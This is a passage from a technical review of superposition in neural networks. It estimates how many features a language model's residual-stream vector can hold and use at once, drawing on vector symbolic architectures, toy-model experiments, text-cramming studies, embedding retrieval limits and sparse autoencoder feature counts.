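A single transformer layer can't search a million features. Some versions of the method find the strongest features first, subtract them and search again, and a stack of layers could in principle do something similar. For one layer with simple readouts, the figures of 37 to 62 are more relevant. The gap between 62 and 250 is information the vector contains but the next layer can't easily use.

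In theory, the vector could hold still more. With 8 bits for each number, it has 32,768 bits, enough to specify which 3,400 of the million features are active. Using all those bits would take a special code, which adding the features' directions does not produce. Li and colleagues describe an extreme code that fits any k active features into 2k numbers. It labels the features from 1 to N and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the labels of the active ones. The code works for 2,048 active features in 4,096 numbers, but some of those numbers would have more than 20,000 digits, and a tiny rounding error would ruin the result. Shi and colleagues point out that a vector's width does not limit how much information it can hold unless the precision of its numbers is fixed.

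### Keeping track of what goes with what

A list of active features doesn't show which ones belong together. If a vector contains "red", "blue", "left" and "right", it could describe a red cup on the left and a blue one on the right, or the reverse. To distinguish the two, the model has to bind each colour to a position.

Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods for doing this with fixed-length vectors. In one simple version, every symbol is a long random list of +1s and −1s, and binding means multiplying two lists position by position. The scene then becomes

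(LEFT × RED) + (RIGHT × BLUE)

To find the colour on the left, we multiply the sum by LEFT. Since LEFT × LEFT is a list of 1s, the first term becomes RED. The second becomes LEFT × RIGHT × BLUE, which resembles no known symbol and acts as noise. RED is therefore the best match in the list of known colours.

Bound pairs still interfere with one another, and each adds about as much noise to the sum as one active feature did before. A system with 100 roles and 10,000 possible fillers has a million possible pairs. By the same formula used for features, a vector of width 4,096 can hold about 37 pairs before a search through all the possible pairs produces false alarms. An event with an agent, an action and an object takes three pairs, so 37 pairs can describe about 12 events. If the vector describes several events together, each pair must also indicate which event it belongs to.

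Looking up one role is easier than listing every pair. Suppose we know that exactly one of 100 colours fills the role LEFT, and we choose the best match. We now make an error only if noise lifts a wrong colour's score above the right one's, which means overcoming a gap of 1 instead of one half. Both scores are noisy, which doubles the variance of their difference, but the wider gap has a larger effect. At the same risk of error, the vector can store up to d/(4 ln 100) pairs, or about 222, twice the 111 for a threshold of one half. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) analyses this kind of noise for sequences stored in a single vector, covering both direct linear readout and readout that picks the best match.

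Their theory also covers memories in which older items gradually fade, so that an endless stream of items never overfills the vector. If each new item shrinks all the older ones by 2%, for example, the total interference never exceeds that of about 25 items at full strength, and an item falls to half its strength after about 34 steps. Such a memory has a stable capacity but no fixed number of slots, and each new item weakens all the older ones instead of replacing one of them.

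Other ways of binding can be less accurate. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1995) combine two vectors by circular convolution, which mixes every number in one with every number in the other. The usual way of undoing this is approximate, so even a single stored pair comes back with some noise. Partly for this reason, Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, tested eleven implementations, measuring how many items a sum can hold and how accurately a bound item comes back. The required width also depends on the task. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, derive separate bounds for testing whether a set contains a symbol and for estimating how many symbols two sets share.

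Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) suggest in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* that the limited capacity of such vectors could be one way to model the limits of human short-term memory. In their experiments, the maximum number of concepts that one vector could usefully store depended only on its number of dimensions. That is plausible for a fixed task and vocabulary, but in the formulas above, capacity also depends somewhat on the number of candidates.

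A model could instead give each role its own subspace, with the colour on the left in one set of dimensions and the colour on the right in another. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, but each subspace is narrower. If we divide 4,096 dimensions into four equal parts, each can hold about 9 features from a repertoire of a million, so the total is again about 37. The total rises only if each subspace draws on a smaller repertoire.

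### Computing with features in superposition

A layer usually has to compute new features as well as detect existing ones. A simple case is the logical AND of two features, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is a question". The obvious method assigns one neuron to each pair. The neuron adds the two readouts, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so it responds only when both features are present. For a million features, this would take about 500 billion neurons.

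*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how neurons can share this work. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds if at least two features in its selection are active. To detect whether features A and B are both active, a readout averages the neurons whose selections include both. Some of these neurons also respond when A is active with another feature C, but only a few, because the selections are random and most don't include C. If few features are active at once, the average is close to 1 when A and B are both active and close to 0 otherwise.

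For a fixed limit on k, they prove that one layer of width about √N, up to logarithmic factors, can do this for every pair of N features, even when the input features are in superposition. (Their abstract gives the larger figure of N^(2/3).) The logarithmic factors make the result hard to apply to real models. When the inputs are not in superposition, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log N, but Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this power is already about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, which is only 20 times fewer neurons than the obvious method needs.

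A linear probe might perfectly separate texts with a feature from texts without it, but only by a tiny margin. Hänni and colleagues also show that for some pairs of such features, no MLP layer can compute their AND in a form that another linear probe could separate. They show that the next layer can compute the AND easily if the readouts stay close to 0 and 1. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model can combine the feature with others.

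Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove the first limits on how many features a layer can compute in this way. Suppose one type of network must be able to compute any list of M different ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. A list of M items has M! possible orders (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(M!) bits, which is about M log₂ M. A layer of width d has about d² weights, each with a fixed number of bits, so M can't exceed the order of d²/log d. The limit has the same form if the network may make some errors.

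For d = 4,096, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors, while a vector of that width has room for 6 × 10¹⁷ directions that overlap by less than 0.2. Computation therefore limits the number of different features far more than storage does. This computational limit covers all the features the layer can compute over all possible inputs, and it applies even when only two are active at a time. We can't infer from it how many contents can be available at once.

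Their explicit construction comes close to the theoretical limit if at most two features are active. For inputs with up to k active features, the resources it needs grow by a factor of order k·2^k·log N. Since k·2^k is 8 for two features and about 10,000 for ten, the method quickly becomes impractical, but nobody has shown that every method must need so many resources.

Li and colleagues calculate the effect of k much more precisely for a simpler method. A threshold unit adds the readouts of two features and reports that both are present if the sum is above 1.5. The most common errors come from pairs with one active feature, where the sum should be 1. There are about kN such pairs, and adding two readouts doubles the variance of the noise. The same reasoning as before then gives

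k = d / (16 ln(kN))

which is about 15 for the worked example. With the best threshold, and requiring only that all the answers are usually correct, the limit rises to about 25. The corresponding figures for detecting single features were 37 and 62, so combining features directly cuts the limit by more than half.

The errors also occur in clusters. If one inactive feature has an unusually high readout, it can cause a false alarm in every pair it forms with an active feature, so the average number of errors can be high even when most vectors produce none. In one simulation by Li and colleagues with a very large repertoire, all 4,096 trials had no errors, even though the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per trial.

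### Errors and active features across layers

When one layer uses the results of another, errors can accumulate. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.095, the value for 37 active features, and passes on all earlier errors unchanged. After ten steps the standard deviation is √10 times larger, or 0.30. A threshold of one half then gives about 48,000 false alarms among a million candidates. If each step instead applies the threshold and passes on clean values of 0 or 1, the expected number of false alarms over all ten steps is less than one.

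This problem affects chains of computation more than storage, because the residual stream carries features forward without recomputing them. But everything later layers add still interferes with a stored feature.

Hänni and colleagues control the errors by alternating layers that compute with layers that restore the values to nearly 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5 this way, again up to logarithmic factors, with twice as many layers as the circuit. The method works for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, provided that few features are active at every stage. The width it requires also grows with the square of the number of active features. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is only a sketch. Adler and Shavit's method recovers the exact values at each stage and encodes them again, so it can continue to any depth without accumulating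 errors.

Researchers disagree about how these results fit together. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts the approximate linear method's capacity of about d^1.5 with the nearly quadratic capacity that Adler and Shavit obtain by applying thresholds after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that the difference between approximate and exact readouts can't explain the gap by itself, because the tasks differ too. Hänni and colleagues' result for all pairs is about one fixed function, whereas Adler and Shavit's lower limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in a large family. This difference in tasks also explains how a single layer can compute all pairs with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's limit seems to allow. Shi and colleagues' reading is more convincing, since a single function can have a much shorter description than an arbitrary member of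 a family.

Computation also increases the number of active features. When k features are active, so are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 features give 105 pairs. A layer that wrote all of these back into the stream would overload it. The repertoire would also grow to about 500 billion possible pairs, which lowers the limit for simple readouts from 37 active features to 19. Since the original features stay in the stream, five active features and their ten pairs would fit, but six features and their fifteen pairs would not. A network therefore has to be selective about which combinations it computes, though these figures don't estimate a model's capacity, because no useful network needs every pair.

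Active features can also build up across layers. If each of 50 layers added two new features and removed none, the stream would contain 100 by the end, enough to cause hundreds of false alarms in the worked example. A deep model therefore has to reuse features, remove old ones or rely on components that each distinguish only a few candidates.

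## Experiments on small networks and on single packed vectors

The limits in the last section assume random or evenly spaced directions. A trained network learns its directions through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of its weights, and might end up with a worse arrangement or not use superposition at all. Researchers can check this in experiments where they set the width and the number of active features. Some experiments use networks small enough to inspect completely, and others pack as much as possible into a single vector of a large model.

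### Compressing sparse features into a few dimensions

The standard experiment comes from "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022). Others had already proposed superposition to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration of it in a neural network.

Their network receives a list x of N feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into d numbers, h = Wx, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

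x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector b contains an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction, so Wᵀh applies the simple readout from the last section to every feature. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where the experimenters choose each feature's importance, Iᵢ. Because they generate the data, they know exactly what the features are, which nobody knows for a real language model.

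In one run, a small network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same progression appeared with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. A network without the ReLU never used superposition and kept only the most important features, one per dimension, because it could not remove small errors. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

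Elhage and colleagues then compressed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions and measured how many dimensions the network used per feature. As sparsity rose, this ratio stayed at one half over a wide range because the features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. The fraction of a dimension given to each feature also clustered at particular values, such as 3/4 (four features forming a tetrahedron in three dimensions) and 2/5 (five features forming a pentagon in two dimensions). These groups lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues think the shapes may be partly peculiar to the toy network, which is a reason not to expect them in a large model.

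Doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features the network learned, even though the number of available directions grows exponentially with width, as described in the last section. Each feature in this experiment has a fixed probability 1 − S of being active, so with N features, an average of k = (1 − S)N are active at once. Compressed sensing requires a width of the order of k ln(N/k). Since k grows in proportion to N, the required width does too. The experiment therefore shows a limit on how many features can be active at once rather than on how many the network can represent in total.

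### Why many active features end superposition

The smallest version of the experiment has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store them in opposite directions, so that the stored number is x₁ − x₂. With opposite directions, if only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly and the ReLU sets the other to zero. If both are active at equal strength, the stored number is zero and both are lost.

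When the two features are equally important and each is active with probability p, dropping one gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, assuming the network outputs that feature's mean value. Storing the two in opposite directions gives an average loss of p²/3.

| Probability that each feature is active | Average error if one feature is dropped | Average error with opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
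| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.33 |

For rare features, the cost of dropping one is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. The cost of overlap depends on how often the two occur together, which is p². At p = 0.01 this makes the overlap a hundred times cheaper, but beyond p = 4/7 it is the worse choice. (Other arrangements are possible too. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved a version of this case without offsets, found that when both features are important and often active, the best solution can give them nearly the same direction.)

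The same reasoning applies with more features, but some interference is then positive, and the network uses slightly negative offsets to remove small amounts of it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it represents only one item at a time. If it may have to represent all the items at once, it can avoid interference by not using superposition.

Across networks trained on data of different sparsity, the switch from dropping a feature to superposing it was abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues call it a phase change. Within one trained network, each further active feature only adds interference, so the phase change does not imply a hard limit on how many features can be active at once.

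Which features occur together also matters. In another run, a network with ten dimensions represented 20 features in two groups of ten, and the features in each group were always active together. The network gave the features within a group nearly perpendicular directions, so all ten could be active at once with very little interference. Most of the overlap was between groups. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where their overlap did no harm. If large models learn similar arrangements, they should represent a familiar combination of features more accurately than an unfamiliar one of the same size, and no single value of k would describe their capacity.

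The trade-off is similar when the network has to compute something. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. With dense features, each neuron served one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons served several features, until all of them did. The network still produced a useful approximation of the absolute values.

### More room for important features

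Training gives features different amounts of capacity, whereas the worked examples in the last section treated all features alike. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a fixed total to be divided among features. A feature's capacity is its share of a dimension, as defined in the last section. Training reaches its optimum when no transfer of capacity from one feature to another would lower the error. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if, even then, more capacity would lower the error more there than elsewhere. It gets none if its first small amount of capacity would lower the error less than the same amount elsewhere. The remaining features share dimensions.

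The best allocation of dimensions to features can be solved exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, the d most important features each get one of the network's d dimensions to themselves, and the rest get none. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes a fixed positive or negative value with equal chance, has a kurtosis of 1/p. Such features therefore share dimensions only if they are active less than a third of the time.

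When features are sparser, they also share dimensions over a wider range of importance. Let λ be the importance above which a feature gets a full dimension. If features are active 5% of the time, those with importance between about λ/10 and λ share dimensions. At 1%, the range extends down to about λ/50. A feature that is important enough still gets its own dimension, however rare it is. When six equally important features occupy three dimensions, each gets half a dimension, but if one is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others, it gets a whole one.

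A representation that many later components use presumably matters a lot for a language model's predictions. If training allocates capacity in a large model as it does in these toy networks, such a representation could have less interference than the average feature, and crowding would mostly affect rare details. But no one has shown this with the toy networks, which don't have many later components.

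### How error changes with width and load

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used almost the same network to measure how the error falls as the vector gets wider. They also controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, a part of training that gradually shrinks the weights. With strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. When they replaced decay with a term that pulls the length of each feature's weight vector towards 1, the network represented all the features.

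With little superposition, the error came mostly from features the network had dropped, so it depended on how often those features occurred. With strong superposition, the error was close to proportional to 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the squared overlap between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. The error fell faster than 1/d only when feature frequencies dropped off very steeply.

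At width d, about d²/2 of the features, generally the more frequent ones, had squared overlaps near the lowest possible average, and the rest overlapped more. If the pattern extends to a width of 4,096, that would be about 8 million features.

Liu and colleagues also varied the load, meaning the average number of active features, and the error rose roughly in proportion. Combined with the effect of width, this makes the error approximately proportional to k/d, the same ratio that gave the squared error of a readout from random directions. The limit in these trained networks is therefore graded, and a vector twice as wide can carry about twice as many active features with the same error. However, the tested loads were small. The load experiment used 1,000 features and 63 dimensions, and with the chosen frequencies the average could not exceed about 7.5 active features.

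Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with between 100 million and 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that produces the final token scores, the average squared overlap between tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The part of the prediction error that depended on model size fell as d to the power −0.91, so doubling the width would cut it by about 47%. This agrees well with the toy network, but it isn't a controlled test of width. Wider models are also deeper and have more weights, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the error due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Lower average error also doesn't show how many things a model can use together.

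### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single input vector can hold in a trained language model. They kept the model's weights fixed and placed one vector before the text. They then adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model correctly predicted each next token from the vector and the text so far. They optimised a new vector for every text.

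A text counted as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. The model received the true preceding tokens at each step, so a wrong prediction couldn't cause later errors.

| Model | Longest stored passage from books, in tokens | Longest stored sequence of random words, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
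| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The model can predict many tokens of ordinary prose without the vector. Random words remove most of that advantage, but one vector still stored almost 800 tokens of them. A vector could store a longer text if the text was easier for the model to predict, but it contributed about the same number of bits for books, recent fan fiction and, in the Llama models, random words.

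Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet the Llama model stored more than three times as much book text in one vector, so width did not determine capacity. At 16 bits per number, such a vector has room for about 1,931 tokens from Llama's vocabulary. One vector increased the number of tokens that Llama-3.2-1B predicted correctly by 426, or 22% of that maximum. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and 16 vectors stored 7,168 tokens.

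The figure of 1,568 is far above the few dozen features that simple readouts could reliably detect in the worked example, but the two numbers measure different things. The model has to produce only one token at each step, and the preceding text indicates which one comes next. The test never requires the model to use token 50 and token 900 in the same computation. The experiment therefore shows that the vector stores the whole text, but not that the whole text is available at once.

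Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found that two learned vectors, in the right arrangement, let a model produce hundreds of tokens in a single pass rather than one at a time. With only one learned vector, the model couldn't produce more than one token. So a model doesn't always need to recover packed text in sequence. But a transformer makes one prediction per position, so hundreds of tokens must come from hundreds of positions, each of which has to extract only its own token. The experiment shows that many positions can extract tokens in parallel, but leaves open whether any one position can combine what the others extract.

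Packed vectors also seem to differ from those a model normally uses. *CoRoVA* (2025), which describes a system for completing computer code, reports an attempt to train a small network to produce packed vectors directly from text. The network could only memorise a small set of examples. The same text could correspond to vectors that were far apart, and a slight change to a vector often produced completely different text. If the vector were a sum of feature directions, a slight change should cause only slight errors in the readouts. In this respect, packed vectors are more like the polynomial code in the last section, where a tiny rounding error ruins the result.

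*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, 2026) reports a similar drawback to giving packed vectors a more ordinary structure. Tying one of the two learned vectors to an existing embedding of the text's meaning sharply reduced reconstruction accuracy, but a looser requirement that preserved only the relations between different texts did not.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a vector can reproduce a text perfectly and still be a poor basis for doing anything else with it. The method adds tokens to the vector one at a time and requires perfect reconstruction after each addition. In the middle layers, the packed vector received 20–60% of all attention, and the model's ordinary language abilities broke down. Attention was concentrated this way with 32 tokens as well as with 512, so overfilling the vector can't easily explain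 it. According to the paper's causal analysis, the concentration is a symptom of the packing, not the cause of the lost abilities.

### What a dot product can select

Search systems test a much less flexible way of reading a vector. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a single vector, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every set of k documents out of n, some query returns that set.

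Suppose all vectors have length 1, and every wanted document must score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit into a space of d dimensions. This gives

d ≥ ln(number of sets of k documents) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of a hundred and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The minimum grows almost in proportion to the set size k, but only with the logarithm of the number of documents n.

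The theorem also applies to the residual stream, with the stream's vector as the query, the directions that later components read as the documents, and the active features as the wanted documents. In 4,096 dimensions with a million features, no encoding can make every set of about 1,300 features readable with that gap. Unlike the limit of 37, this limit holds even if the vector isn't a sum of feature directions. It applies only when the reader takes fixed dot products, so it doesn't conflict with the 1,568 packed tokens, which a whole language model decoded with the help of the preceding text.

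The formula gives only a minimum width. To see what is achievable, Weller and colleagues removed the language model and optimised the document and query vectors directly, so that every pair of documents could be retrieved. For each width, they added documents until the optimisation failed. Retrieving every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula's minimum was 4. They fitted a cubic curve to the results for small widths and extrapolated limits of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

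That extrapolation is probably much too pessimistic. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap was about 0.11. If a query vector is the sum of two document vectors, both wanted documents score at least 0.89 and all others at most 0.22 (before rescaling the query to length 1). This construction works as long as no overlap exceeds one third, which allows about 10⁴⁹ documents in 4,096 dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves a similar result, that the dimension needed for the best possible quality grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

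Weller and colleagues also tested real embedding models, with between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, on a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100 results. Models with more dimensions did better, but even the best placed fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two results on a smaller version with 46 people, which the optimised vectors had solved with 12 dimensions.

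Width can't explain such a large failure. Each description lists fewer than 50 of the 1,850 things. Suppose each thing has a random direction, and each person's vector is the sum of the directions for the things that person likes. In 4,096 dimensions, interference would have a standard deviation of at most 0.11, and the two correct people would rank above the other 49,998 for almost every query. In 1,024 dimensions, about 95% of the correct people would still be among the top 100. The space has enough room for an ordinary superposition code, but the models haven't learned one that suits this task. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of correct people in its top ten from almost nothing to only 2.8%.

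Later work supports this reading. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent analyses which found that geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT. It reports that on realistic benchmarks, too, retrieval models often perform far below what the arrangement of their document vectors would allow. It also proves that for a broad class of learning methods, finding a good query encoder can be hard even when one exists. Measuring the effect of dimension in practice therefore requires changing it separately from the model. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) does this by using embeddings both narrower and wider than the encoder that produces them.

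Weller and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, the 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. An embedding model has to compress each person's description into one vector before it receives the query, whereas a language model can use attention to search all the descriptions for apples when a query mentions them.

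## How many features are active at once inside large models

In a trained language model, unlike in the small networks, researchers have to infer the features from the vectors. They mostly do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Published counts of active features per token range from about ten to almost 300, but much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the autoencoder.

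### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a vector

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, were among the first to apply the method to a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They collected vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained an autoencoder to reproduce them in two steps. The first step, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

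fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the vector, eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads feature i, and bᵢ is an adjustable offset. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves most features inactive. The second step, the decoder, adds up the active features:

x′ = c + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Each wᵢ is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant vector. The difference between x and x′ is the reconstruction error, and the number of strengths above zero is the active count, k.

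An autoencoder trained only to reduce the error would have no reason to use few features. Templeton and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the total strength of the active ones. If all directions have length 1, training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The researchers' choice of λ affects k. Suppose a vector contains three features at right angles, with strengths of 5, 2 and 0.4. The best value for each is its true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative.

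| Penalty λ | Strengths after training | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.9, 1.9, 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5, 0, 0 | 1 |

The vector is the same in every row. The penalty also makes the remaining features look weaker than they are. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting all others to zero. With k = 2, the example gives strengths of 5 and 2. But every token has exactly k active features, whether it is a comma or a person's name, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. In a third design, JumpReLU, each feature has its own threshold. The number of active features can vary from token to token, but researchers still control the average through a penalty.

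### Counts from Claude, GPT-4 and open models

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the vectors. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7%.

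More recent autoencoders for open models are smaller. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models and fixes k at 50 or 100. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes versions with small, medium and large targets for k. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses versions with a low target. *SLAM* (2026), a method for watermarking text, uses the older Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained their own autoencoders for ten models.

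| Source | Model | Dictionary size | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 on average |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten open models | four times the width | 64 |
| *SLAM* | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 53–83, depending on layer |
| *SLAM* | Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 37–75, depending on layer |
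| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Gemma 3 27B | 16,384 | 10–20 |

The largest of the three Gemma models in the table has the lowest count, but *SLAM* chose autoencoders with few active features for it. In six layers of Gemma 2 9B, the standard autoencoder had more than 100 active features, and *SLAM* used one with fewer instead. Each of these layers therefore has two published counts.

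Dictionary size doesn't directly measure the repertoire either, because researchers choose it too. An autoencoder with 16 million entries returns up to 16 million directions whatever the vectors contain. Better evidence for a large repertoire is that many of the directions have a recognisable meaning. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues could also steer the model's output by changing features. They found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary needed to be to include a feature for it.

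Larger dictionaries add missing features, but they also split broad features into narrower ones, so some of the added features only divide the same content more finely. Many features are also rarely active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examined one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, where 21,000 dictionary features were active at some point. The study counted the equivalent of 5,600 after giving less weight to the rarely active ones.

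### Is there a correct active count?

The reconstruction error can't determine k, because adding active features generally reduces the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders. With 16 million features, the formula gives 30% unexplained variance at k = 32 and 23% at k = 128, and the error keeps falling between those values. A larger dictionary can also make up for a smaller k. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a dictionary with an entry for every possible vector would reconstruct everything with one active feature but reveal nothing about how the model works.

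In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the choice of k on artificial data whose true features were known. They placed 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. An autoencoder with k set to 11 recovered the features exactly. With k at 18, it still recovered many of them correctly, but with k at 5, every dictionary entry mixed several features. Entries merged features that often occurred together, and could also contain a negative amount of a feature that rarely occurred with them. For example, an entry for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

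The mixed dictionary nevertheless had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features limited to the same count (4.88), so training with too small a k favours the wrong features.

Mixing also makes dictionary directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest when k was correct, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for this minimum in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, the k this method indicated was also the k at which a few autoencoder features best detected known properties of a text. They conclude that most autoencoders in use have too low a k, which would make many of the counts in the table underestimates. This is the best available way to estimate the number of active features instead of choosing it. But it assumes that the model has one definite set of features, and the main tests on artificial data used features at right angles to each other,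 unlike features in superposition.

Two autoencoders with the same k can find different features, so a stable number of active features does not show that the features themselves are stable. For each model they studied, Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random starting values. Between 44% and 68% of the features had a close match in another run, depending on the model. Of the 50 GPT-2 features whose removal harmed predictions most, only about 3 had a match. Adding a small penalty on the features' total strength raised the share of these top features with a match from 6% to 95%, while the average number of active features hardly changed, from 64.0 to 63.5.

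### What the reconstruction leaves out

Standard figures for explained variance can hide large errors. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This comes from massive activations, a few extremely large values that early layers write into the stream, often at the first token. Any autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores well, even if it reproduces little else. If the direction accounts for a share s of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

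total unexplained share ≈ (1 − s) × unexplained share of everything else

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance, but most of that variance lay along one direction, and the autoencoder left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. Across the models, 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The 65% of variance explained that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet is hard to interpret without knowing whether one direction dominated there too.

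Some of the unexplained variance presumably comes from rare features that the dictionary has no room for. A larger dictionary would then help, but perhaps only up to a point. When the GPT-4 formula is extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary, about 20% of the variance is still unexplained at k = 32 and 18% at k = 128. Gao and colleagues suggest that the vectors may also contain noise or other structure that does not break down into a few features.

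*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the autoencoders' error vectors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Multiplying the original vector by a fixed matrix predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. The autoencoders were therefore failing to reproduce much of the content in particular subspaces. In middle layers, the part of the error that the matrix could not predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, but shrank as k increased. When a new autoencoder was trained on this part, the features it found were less interpretable. Leaving out either part of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A count of active features therefore omits information that the model uses, and some of this information may not consist of separate features.

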